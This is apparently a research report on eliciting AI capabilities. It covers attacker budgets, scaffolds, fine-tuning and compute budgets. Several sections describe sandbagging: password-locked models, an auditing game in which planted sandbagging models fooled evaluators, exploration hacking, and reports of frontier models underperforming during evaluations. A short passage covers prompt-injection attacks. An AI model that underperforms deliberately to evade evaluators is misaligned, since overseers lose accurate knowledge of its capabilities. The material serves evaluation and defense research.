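If attackers want money, an evaluator can at least base a guess about their spending on what they stand to gain. METR's review describes a measure called cost-of-pass, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt at a theft costs $400 and works 5% of the time, one success costs $8,000 on average. A thief would have good reason to pay that to steal $50,000, but not to steal $3,000. An evaluator can use this comparison to decide roughly how much elicitation to allow for, although it doesn't help with attackers who have political motives or simply want to do damage.

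Even a good estimate of an attacker's reach will go out of date, because an attacker with a constant budget can later afford set-ups that were too expensive when the evaluator ran the test. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that a fixed level of capability becomes much cheaper over time, while the best available performance requires more and more spending.

Attackers also benefit from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The AI Security Institute found that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. In 2026 it found a narrower gap. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched the February performance of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on 70 cyber tasks.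 An estimate that assumes attackers have only last year's open models will soon be too low.

The target is still useful. If the estimate for a well-funded group is far below the danger threshold, errors in the guess matter little.

### Ordinary use and the rare skilled user

Most organisations that test models want to know whether a model will help their own staff or customers, and are not worried about attackers. The International Network recommends that a test of a customer-facing application approximate real prompts, styles of interaction and levels of difficulty. Ordinary use is also the easiest target to check, since an evaluator can compare the test with records of how people use the product.

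However, an average hides the most successful users. In the online shop example, 2% of users have a custom scaffold that succeeds 55% of the time, and they raise the average by only about one percentage point. If a million people use the model for this task, that is 20,000 people with more than three times the average success rate. A company choosing software can ignore this group, but someone assessing misuse has to consider it because one of these users may be enough to cause the harm.

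The average also changes when people use the model differently. If most of the chat users switched to the coding assistant, making the shares 20%, 78% and 2%, the score for ordinary use would rise from 16.5% to 26.5% with no change to the model. An ordinary-use score therefore needs a date and a description of the users, much as a score for an attacker's reach needs a description of the attacker.

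A single evaluation can have more than one target. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model with several American ones. For the capability tests, CAISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, to reduce refusals and measure "maximal capabilities". These safeguards are separate from the model and include filters that block dangerous requests. For the tests of safeguards and security, CAISI switched the safeguards back on to match what the public gets. CAISI describes both configurations, which readers need to know to interpret the results.

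Even CAISI's capability tests fell well short of the models' upper limits. CAISI left the models' refusal training in place. To keep results comparable, it ran the agent tests in versions of one simple scaffold, ReAct, with a fixed budget for each test.

### A common scaffold or a tuned one

If two models run in the same scaffold with the same budget, the evaluator can attribute most of the difference between their scores to the models. CAISI (2026) kept both constant for this reason when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, in April. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones. If each model had run in a scaffold built by a different team, some of that gap might have come from differences between the scaffolds.

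This approach lowers scores. CAISI acknowledges that its results on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' results, probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. The comparison between models is still sound if every model loses the same amount, but not if ReAct suits one model better than another.

That can happen even with scaffolds not designed for any particular company's models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) mentions preliminary measurements in METR's two general scaffolds. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in the more elaborate Triframe. An evaluator who used only one of these scaffolds would have unintentionally given one model a slight advantage.

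CAISI checked that its copies of the Chinese models worked properly by reproducing some of the developers' published scores. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Matching that score is good evidence that the copy worked, but it doesn't show whether the ReAct agent scaffold suited the model, because answering multiple-choice questions doesn't require a scaffold.

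Tuning a scaffold for each model brings the score closer to what a skilled attacker could achieve, but it also makes the score depend on the tester's skill. A team that has worked with Claude models for two years might gain ten points by tuning a scaffold for Claude, and only four for a model it received last week. The team can't easily tell whether the six-point difference is due to the models or to its own experience. Giving each model the same number of days helps only partly, since the team can get more done in a day with a familiar model.

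### What direct comparisons of scaffolds have found

The more tuning changes the score, the more this choice matters. In METR's February 2026 study, the most direct test of scaffolds that companies have tuned for their own models, neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 did significantly better than METR's own scaffolds.

METR had compared each company's product with whichever of its own scaffolds seemed to suit the model better. The study therefore supports METR's practice of choosing between two general scaffolds more than using one scaffold for everything. It covered only two models, though METR had seen no major improvement in earlier trials of Claude Code with two other Anthropic models, or of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

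The transcripts suggest why the products did no better. Both products have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, found only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, Opus 4.5 used most of its limited number of queries on a script that did not print the results. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. A programmer using the product would have caught some of these mistakes, so a scaffold that works well for ordinary use may be a poor choice for measuring what a model can do alone.

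METR tested scaffolds specialised for a model, but a scaffold specialised for a task may make much more difference. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports a test by Semgrep, a security company, of how well AI systems find a flaw that lets website users open other people's records. Systems were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of real flaws they found with the share of their reports that were correct. Two configurations of Claude Code scored 28% and 37%, while Semgrep's own purpose-built pipeline scored between 53% and 61%.

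This evidence is weaker than METR's, because Semgrep was testing its own product and the comparison doesn't separate the scaffold's effect from that of other differences between the systems. But the result is plausible, because a company that looks for such flaws every day can build its knowledge of where they occur into its software. A criminal who specialises in the same flaws could do the same. METR's finding that commercial coding scaffolds add little is therefore much more reassuring about comparisons between models than about an attacker's reach.

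Small changes can matter too when models have similar scores. For the mathematics tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai to request an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without this prompt, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. On problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, GLM-5.2 came second of five models with 97.8%. A score five points lower would have put it last, although the scores were too close for the order to mean much.

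CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on these tests match those it published in May, before GLM-5.2 came out, so those models presumably ran with different prompts from GLM-5.2's. CAISI uses a common scaffold for agents, but for the Chinese models it follows the developer's recommendations for settings such as the system prompt and temperature. This is a reasonable compromise, since recommended settings are easy to adopt and don't depend on the tester's skill. The drawback is that a company that publishes a well-chosen prompt will get a better score than one that doesn't.

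### Choosing from a common menu

CAISI already uses a method, though for a different purpose, that adapts the set-up to each model while limiting the influence of the tester's skill. To test how easily outsiders could hijack an agent with instructions hidden in emails or documents, it collected 31 publicly available attacks and tried the same 31 on every model. For each model and type of attack, it found the most effective one on a development set, then measured that attack on a separate test set.

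An evaluator could do the same with scaffolds. With four scaffolds, 50 tuning tasks and three attempts at each, the selection would take 600 attempts per model. The final test would then use only the scaffold that worked best for each model. Every model would get the same selection effort, and one that happens to work badly in ReAct would not score lower because of it. METR's use of two scaffolds is an informal version of this, although its study doesn't describe a separate set of tasks for choosing between them.

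The menu would still miss pipelines that aren't on it, such as Semgrep's. To estimate an attacker's reach, the evaluator would have to add a scaffold built for the task, using roughly the budget and skill the attacker could manage. In Appendix C of its draft guidance on misuse, NIST distinguishes between measurements close enough to real misuse to support a conclusion about a model's absolute performance and those that show only how one model compares with another. Using the same scaffold for every model can work very well for comparisons. CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is a comparison, and the underlying scores do not establish the most that someone with the model's weights could achieve.

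## Whether adequate elicitation must include fine-tuning

Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune the model as well as build a better scaffold for it. The published guidelines differ on whether evaluators must fine-tune it too.

METR went furthest, asking in its 2024 guidelines for "at least basic finetuning" so that the model follows instructions, uses its tools and works as an agent. Evaluators would then use further training or better scaffolds to fix the failures that remained on the tuning set. In an accompanying overview, METR wrote that evaluators with the model's weights, or with a more flexible fine-tuning service, could probably improve agents significantly more than it had.

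Developers now usually do the basic training before outsiders test a model. METR's study of GPT-4 agents found that OpenAI's post-training had produced most of the improvement. The remaining disagreement is about whether adequate elicitation also requires training the model for the particular capability under test, such as finding software flaws.

NIST's draft guidance on misuse lists fine-tuning as one way to maximise performance, but the list uses "or", so developers can choose another. Other parts of the draft favour a stricter reading, in which fine-tuning is required. The draft also covers models that "could be easily modified" to perform well at dangerous tasks, and a developer can hardly judge whether a model fits that description without considering fine-tuning.

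None of the five techniques in UK AISI's 2025 post changes the model's weights. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's best-practice document for third-party evaluators, also includes no such technique. It deals with prompts and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort. Both bodies define elicitation as work done after a model's training, which could include fine-tuning, and UK AISI staff were fine-tuning models in 2025. The Network may have left fine-tuning out because many of the document's readers can access a model only through a commercial provider.

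### Attackers who have the weights

The simplest argument for requiring fine-tuning is that some attackers can do it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, and a thief could fine-tune a stolen one. A developer that tests only the model it releases learns little about what these people could make of it.

OpenAI accepted this argument when it released two open-weight models in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. OpenAI therefore made, but did not release, its own adversarial versions of the larger model.

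In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they let the model browse the web and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges.

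The fine-tuned versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger threshold in both fields. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss-120b with other open-weight models in biology, and on most tests at least one existing model already scored at or near its level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead with the release.

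This is good evidence that a developer can fine-tune for the worst case before a release and use the results. But OpenAI was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the outcome. Its training methods were probably better than most attackers' in 2025, but attackers can keep the weights and apply whatever methods appear later. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* makes this point about open models in general. A team of testers can approximate what a lone terrorist could do, but probably not what the whole machine learning research community could do over several years.

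Attackers also have better models to start from than they used to, because the AI Security Institute now estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by only four to seven months on cyber tasks.

### Refusals that hide a capability

A second argument is that refusals lower a model's score even when it could have done the work. METR treats them as spurious failures because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. But evaluators may not have to do that training themselves, because developers often have a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to help even with harmful requests, that they can share. Refusals are therefore a good reason to test a different version of the model, but a weaker reason to require every evaluator to fine-tune.

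### Models that underperform on purpose

The sandbagging argument is harder to answer with a helpful-only version. A sandbagging model attempts the task and gets it wrong, so its failures may look like ordinary mistakes. If it does this strategically, prompting it to try harder may have no effect.

Researchers study the problem with password-locked models, which they train to do badly unless the prompt contains a particular password. They supply the password to measure the model's real ability, then test how much of it other methods recover. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability, even when the demonstrations covered a narrower range of subjects than the test. When they had no demonstrations but could judge the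 model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

A year later, *The Elicitation Game* introduced a more resistant kind of model, the one whose programming ability only fine-tuning could recover. The paper also tested steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, but steering failed even on the multiple-choice questions where prompts had worked. It concluded that evaluators should prefer fine-tuning where possible, and that combining techniques seemed to help.

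In both studies, researchers applied known techniques to models they knew were hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested a more realistic situation, in which the evaluators did not know which models were underperforming. For the final game, a red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks.

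In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts and tried many prompts, including worked examples, instructions to underperform and Bible verses. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It also said it was confident that only one model, Cedar, was fit for deployment, but Cedar was a sandbagger.

The red team trained Cedar, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, to imitate one with 8 billion, so its wrong answers resembled a weaker model's genuine mistakes. Prompting improved Cedar less than it improved some of the harmless models.

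In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to sixteen solutions per task from a stronger model. It usually trained on one solution, repeated many times, and kept the version of the model that improved most. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tasks, and the team raised its estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%.

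The other sandbagger, Oak, was hiding only its hacking ability. The blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on a hacking solution. It trained Oak on general reasoning and programming instead, saw no improvement in hacking, and no longer judged Oak likely to be sandbagging. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on a single hacking solution, and its score on hacking tasks rose by about 35 percentage points.

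The blue team also tried training the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither sandbagger improved, and most scores got worse. Earlier researchers had recovered hidden abilities through training, but often with data much closer to the tests. A helpful-only version of a model, trained not to refuse, may therefore still be sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples of the evaluation task to remove possible sandbagging. Their experiment supports this, but only for underperformance that researchers had planted. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, and models with planted underperformance may be easier to fix than one that reasons about when to fail. The experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary models sandbag. It does show that a careful team can spend 160 hours on prompts and transcripts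 and still clear a model that is sandbagging.

### The costs and failures of fine-tuning

Requiring fine-tuning in every evaluation would overstate what many attackers can do. If a developer keeps a model's weights secure and does not let customers train it, a criminal with an ordinary account is limited to prompts, tools and scaffolds. METR accepts that fine-tuning is then not a concern if the guarantees against theft are strong, although many users may still find clever prompts. Even when weights are secure, some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and NIST warns that customers could use it to train a model on dangerous tasks or make it refuse less often.

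Many outside evaluators also lack the access needed for fine-tuning. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that companies often let evaluators only query a model and read its answers. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. If fine-tuning were compulsory, evaluations under those conditions would count as inadequate, however well done.

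Even when evaluators have the access they need to fine-tune a model, the work is slow and can be dangerous. They need correct demonstrations to train it on. For a test of weapons expertise, few people can write these, and the demonstrations may be hazardous. Fine-tuning also produces a more dangerous model, which someone has to keep secure.

Fine-tuning can also lower a score. The red team in the auditing game found that its training had reduced two harmless models' hacking performance by about ten points, and had to leave those results out of the game. Taylor and colleagues warn that training a reasoning model on another model's solutions could disrupt how it has learned to reason.

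Redwood Research similarly warns about training on human demonstrations. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts might lose a habit that suits it better. Reinforcement learning avoids this by letting the model find its own methods, but a sandbagging model could deliberately never try the good ones, leaving nothing for the training to reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Redwood thinks supervisors could often prevent it by telling the model which strategies to try.

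An evaluator who fine-tunes should therefore test the model before and after, and report the better result. METR has the same rule for choosing among several versions of a model. A low score after fine-tuning is stronger evidence of inability than a low score after prompting alone, but the model may still have the capability.

### Revealing a skill or teaching it

The most difficult objection is that training may give the model an ability it did not have. The single-demonstration results from the auditing game show how easily this can confuse an evaluator:

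| Model and task | Amount the model was hiding | Gain after training on one solution |
|---|---|---|
| Oak (sandbagging), hacking | 13 points | about 35 points |
| Baobab (harmless), science questions | 0 | 10 points |
| Small Llama reference model, some reasoning tasks | 0 | 10 points |

Oak improved by 13 points when the researchers supplied its password, which accounts for less than half of its gain from training. Training may have taught it a better way of using its tools, or the password may not have unlocked everything it could do. The blue team's method also tends to exaggerate gains, because the team chose the version that did best on the evaluation itself.

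Whether fine-tuning teaches a model a new capability or uncovers one it already had doesn't always matter. A thief who steals a model can get attack code from it either way, provided that the thief can obtain any training data needed to teach it. If the evaluators used demonstrations from specialists whom no criminal could hire, they will have overestimated what the thief could do. The distinction matters much more to someone who wants to know whether a model is sandbagging, or what people could do with it without training it.

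The number of training examples a model needs is one clue to whether it already had a capability. An existing capability may emerge after a handful of examples, whereas a new one usually takes many more. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) turns this idea into a measurement. The model predicts the answer to each example before training on it. The loss on that prediction, in bits, is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. The excess description length is the sum of these losses minus the fully trained model's total loss on the same answers. It measures how much predictive information the model absorbed from the data.

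Suppose two models train on the same 1,000 examples, and each starts at 2 bits per answer and finishes at 0.1. They are indistinguishable on ordinary tests before training. The first model drops to 0.1 bits after five examples, so its total is 109.5 bits (5 × 2 + 995 × 0.1). That is 9.5 bits more than the 100 the fully trained model needs for the same examples. The second model improves steadily and averages 1.05 bits per answer, for a total of 1,050 and an excess of 950. Training probably revealed a skill that the first model already had, while the second model probably learned the skill from the examples.

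A model that learns a task from a few examples didn't necessarily have the skill already. One task in the auditing game was noughts and crosses against a computer that always played the same way. After training on a single winning game, most models scored close to 100% because they could repeat the moves. They had learned something new, but it was simple enough to learn from one example.

Evaluators can guard against this by measuring improvement on different tasks from those used in training. But Redwood Research points out that if the training tasks are too different, a model that sandbags only on the test tasks will keep doing so after the training, as Oak did when the blue team trained it on programming.

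A control model can help separate the two effects. Suppose fine-tuning raises the tested model's score on new tasks from 20% to 65%, while the same training raises the score of a model known to lack the skill from 20% to 32%. Teaching might account for about 12 of the 45 points, and the other 33 would suggest a skill the tested model already had. This estimate depends on the two models learning equally fast, which is doubtful if one is much larger. A control may also be hard to find, since the evaluator has to be sure that it doesn't have the same hidden skill.

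The evaluator can also check what the model could do before training by giving it many attempts. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes a model more likely to do what it could already do from training that expands what it can do. An evaluator can't tell which has happened from the type of training alone. Good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more likely.

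If a model solves a problem in 3 of 1,000 attempts before fine-tuning and in 600 afterward, it could already solve the problem before the training. If it never succeeds before fine-tuning, the evaluator can't conclude much. A model with a true success rate of 0.3% would still fail all 1,000 attempts about 5% of the time (0.997^1000), and a model that was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) might fail every time.

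### Rules short of a universal requirement

The case for requiring fine-tuning is strongest when attackers can get the weights. A reasonable rule would require developers to fine-tune a model for the dangerous capability before publishing its weights, and to do the same for a closed model if someone could plausibly steal its weights. NIST already suggests that developers assess the likelihood of theft, including theft by their own staff, so they could use that assessment to decide whether a closed model needs fine-tuning.

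The rule on fine-tuning can be more relaxed for closed models because their developers can correct a mistake. As Redwood Research points out, a developer that keeps its software secure can repeat the evaluation when better training methods appear and respond if the model has become dangerous.

For a closed model that is unlikely to leak, testing a helpful-only version takes much less work, because one version can be used for many evaluations. Redwood argues that if a model underperforms in many situations, the training that makes it helpful-only will probably bring out the behaviour and remove it. For example, this training should remove a general reluctance to do harmful work, as long as it includes some dangerous tasks. The argument fails for a model that sandbags only on a few important tests, because the training may not include anything similar.

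In its post, Redwood doubted that the models of the time could sandbag in such a targeted way. That is a weaker reason for reassurance with recent models. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues cited studies in which frontier models behaved differently during evaluations and adjusted their performance to resemble a weaker system. They still thought basic monitoring would probably catch sandbagging by current models unless someone had trained them to evade it.

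An evaluator who cannot fine-tune a model can add a safety margin to its score instead. METR and NIST both recommend margins without giving a figure, but an evaluator could estimate the size from an open-weight model of similar ability. If fine-tuning raised that model's score from 40% to 52%, adding 12 points to the evaluated model's score would be a reasonable start. The estimate would be rough, because fine-tuning helps some models and tasks more than others. It would also be little use against sandbagging, because the gap between a sandbagging model's score and its true ability could be any size.

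A better check for sandbagging is to train the model briefly on one correct solution to a task of the kind being tested. This takes far less work than OpenAI's worst-case training, and it recovered the hidden ability of both sandbaggers in the final auditing game. If the score rose a lot, the evaluator would know not to rely on the original score, though the gain wouldn't prove that the model had been sandbagging.

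METR also suggested that evaluators test their whole elicitation procedure on a password-locked model, to see whether they get the same score as they would without the lock. The test does not prescribe a method, so a team that could recover the ability with prompts alone would pass. After the blue team's experience with Cedar, few teams should expect to manage that. METR did not make the test compulsory, and a procedure that passes could still fail on a model that had developed its own way of underperforming.

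These options need different kinds of access:

| Option | What an outside evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning for a dangerous capability | The weights or a flexible fine-tuning service, suitable training data and several weeks |
| Brief training on one solution | A basic fine-tuning service and one correct solution per kind of task |
| Helpful-only version | Ordinary queries to a version supplied by the developer |
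| Safety margin | The model's score, plus fine-tuning results from a similar open-weight model |
| Password-locked check | A locked copy of a comparable model, made by the developer or from open weights |

Charnock and colleagues class helpful-only models as black-box access, the most limited kind they recommend, and fine-tuning as white-box access, the fullest. They propose white-box access when a model is much more capable than its predecessors or when the decision to release it depends on the evaluation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe black-box access corresponds to the code's "best practice" and white-box access to its "more innovative" methods, so an evaluator may find it hard to use the code to insist on fine-tuning.

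Developers also worry about white-box access, with good reason. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safeguards may learn how to defeat them, and that knowledge could leak. A developer can reduce this risk by running the training on its own computers. The evaluator then supplies the examples and gets answers from the trained model without holding the weights. For brief training on one solution, the evaluator would need to send only one example for each kind of task.

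## How large a compute budget is enough

Evaluators also have to decide how long to let the model work on each task. METR's 2024 protocol set the token budget by price, at no less than twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. NIST's Practice 4.1 and the International Network's document give no amount. For several years the choice hardly mattered, because agents lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, and a larger budget mostly led to longer failed attempts. In 2026, UK AISI published two studies in which recent models made good use of much larger budgets, at least on some kinds of task.

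### Fifty million tokens for hacking tasks

The institute ran the first study with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each organisation gave models a selection of its private hacking tasks. The institute allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where in each turn the model acts once and receives the result. No model can take in 50 million tokens at once, so the institute added compaction, which condenses the earlier part of an attempt to make room for more.

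According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Larger budgets helped older models too, but models released in November 2025 gained more from them.

An attempt cost the institute about $10 on average and always less than $60. At Irregular, easy tasks cost under $1, most hard ones up to $20, and a few close to $100. A single long attempt is therefore cheap, and the expense comes from repeating attempts. At the $10 average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Comparing six versions of a prompt this way would cost about $21,000, still a small part of the $2 million that METR had in mind for a whole evaluation in 2024.

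The two organisations made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and they could not fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. They also tested only hacking, where an agent can try an attack and find out at once whether it worked.

### A curve instead of a score

In July, the institute's Science of Evaluations team extended the work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and medicine. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends that evaluators report a capability curve, which plots measured performance against the compute the model was allowed to use. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound on the model's capability.

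In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain how to use one set of long attempts to plot a model's success rate at every token budget up to the limit. The curve shows the share of attempts that have reached the right answer by each budget. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task, with 50 million tokens for each. Four succeed, after 0.8, 3, 12 and 40 million tokens, and one never does. The success rate is then 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 10 million, 60% at 20 million and 80% at 50 million.

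Those figures for smaller budgets are right only if the agent would have worked the same way with less compute. People plan a job differently when they have a day to do it instead of a week. In its July review of agent metrics, METR recommends telling agents their budget in advance, although it does not know how much difference this makes in practice.

In the institute's July study, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. Raising it from 1 million to 5 million improved performance by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. On HealthBench, however, which tests answers to medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within the budget that evaluators normally use.

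The institute also recalculated time horizons on its cyber tasks, this time defining the horizon as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to roughly 14 hours with 50 million, a sevenfold increase for 20 times the tokens. These horizons are for narrow hacking challenges, so they are not comparable with METR's 50% horizons on software tasks.

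Longer tasks need more tokens, which explains much of the change. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the institute found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. This minimum rose with the time a skilled person would take, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task ten times as long would therefore need about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so it lowers the time horizon more than it lowers the average score. No model finished The Last Ones, the 20-hour attack on a simulated corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

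A tight budget can also hide how fast models are improving. For models released over the previous year, the institute's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows about sixfold in a year, but with a trend 60% steeper it would grow about seventeenfold.

### Why some software tasks gain less

The 25% improvement on software benchmarks starts from a budget of 1 million tokens, and many published evaluations already allow more than that. McFadyen and colleagues calculated how much performance lay beyond the usual budgets. The last column here divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets:

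| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end), tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
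| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gains on both software benchmarks are small, but for different reasons. SWE-Bench Pro scores had nearly stopped rising with extra tokens. TerminalBench scores were still rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath scores, and the gain was small only because the researchers raised the token budget by about a third. The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems, so it is much less certain than the others.

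METR's evidence on software also suggests that larger budgets bring modest gains. In its February 2026 comparison of scaffolds, METR looked for a sudden rise at the end of each agent's curve, which would have suggested that the agent was rushing to submit answers before its tokens ran out. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget barely changed its time horizon. In the March study, AISI cites METR's results as a reason to doubt that its own findings apply to all software tasks.

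One likely explanation is that METR's budgets were already enough for most of the tasks those models could do. Larger software projects can use far more compute. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks, and made progress that earlier models could not.

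### From 5% to 30%

In the institute's March study, each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. The institute illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million.

Going from 2 million to 50 million multiplies the budget by 25, which is 4.64 doublings (log₂ 25). If the success rate rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the budget, each doubling adds 25/4.64, or about 5.4 points. With the budget *B* in millions of tokens, the success rate in per cent is

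*s*(*B*) = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(*B*/2).

Suppose the developer has promised stronger protections for any model that succeeds at least 20% of the time. The model has to gain 15 percentage points to reach that threshold, which takes about 2.8 doublings of the token budget, to about 14 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would record 17.5% and conclude that the model didn't need the stronger protections.

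The line cannot hold at every budget, because a success rate must lie between 0% and 100%. This line falls below 0% at budgets under about 1 million tokens and reaches 100% at about 410 billion tokens, which would cost $410,000 per attempt at $1 per million tokens. A real curve has to flatten at both ends, and it will flatten sooner at the top if the model can solve only some of the tasks, say 60%, at any budget.

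*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found diminishing returns to larger compute budgets among models from every release period examined. The budget at which scores peaked has generally grown over time. The analysis compares published results from many models, so it is good evidence that returns diminish but a poor guide to the budget at which they will diminish for any one model.

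Two points are also too few to show that the line is straight. If most of the gain from 5% to 30% came from tasks solved after 30 million tokens, the model would cross the threshold much later than 14 million tokens. An evaluator needs several points along the curve before trusting an estimate between them, and should be even more cautious about extending the line beyond the largest budget tested.

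### Stopping when the curve is flat

Evaluators commonly add compute until the score levels off, so they have to decide what counts as flat. McFadyen and colleagues measure growth over the last doubling of the budget and call it weak if it is less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. For example, a score that rises from 62.0% to 62.2% between 25 and 50 million tokens is growing at 0.2/log₁₀ 2, or about 0.7 points per tenfold increase, so it counts as flat.

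With realistic amounts of data, a single attempt can decide whether the curve counts as flat or still rising. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks make 355 attempts. If the last doubling of the budget adds one success, the score rises by 0.28 percentage points, or 0.94 points per tenfold increase, and the curve counts as flat. A second extra success doubles that rate, and the curve counts as still rising. McFadyen and colleagues offer the cut-off only to describe their results, and an evaluator who used it to decide when to stop would need many more attempts.

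A curve can also stay flat for a long way before it rises. If an evaluator had counted only complete attacks on The Last Ones, the score would have been zero at 5, 10 and 20 million tokens, and the rule would have ended the test before any model succeeded. The institute instead gave partial credit for each of the 32 steps, which revealed the progress.

Early data can mislead in the same way. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls that researchers expected the curves on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to flatten quickly. The curves seemed to level off slightly between 12 and 20 samples, but the effect disappeared as more data came in.

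Agents sometimes stop working before their budget runs out. In PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a small language model by training it, but joelbkr reports that several recent models stopped after two to four hours on average. Their curves would be flat from then on, even if the remaining hours could have been useful. Evaluators should therefore check how attempts ended before they treat a flat curve as a limit. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, most unsuccessful attempts on all five main benchmarks ended with tokens left because the model kept submitting much the same answer.

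### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can spend 10 million tokens in series, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on ten separate attempts of 1 million each. A long attempt gives the model time to explore and correct its mistakes. Separate attempts give it a fresh start if the first idea was bad. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at each benchmark's largest budget, counting a task as solved if any of the attempts succeeded:

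| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten attempts sharing the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

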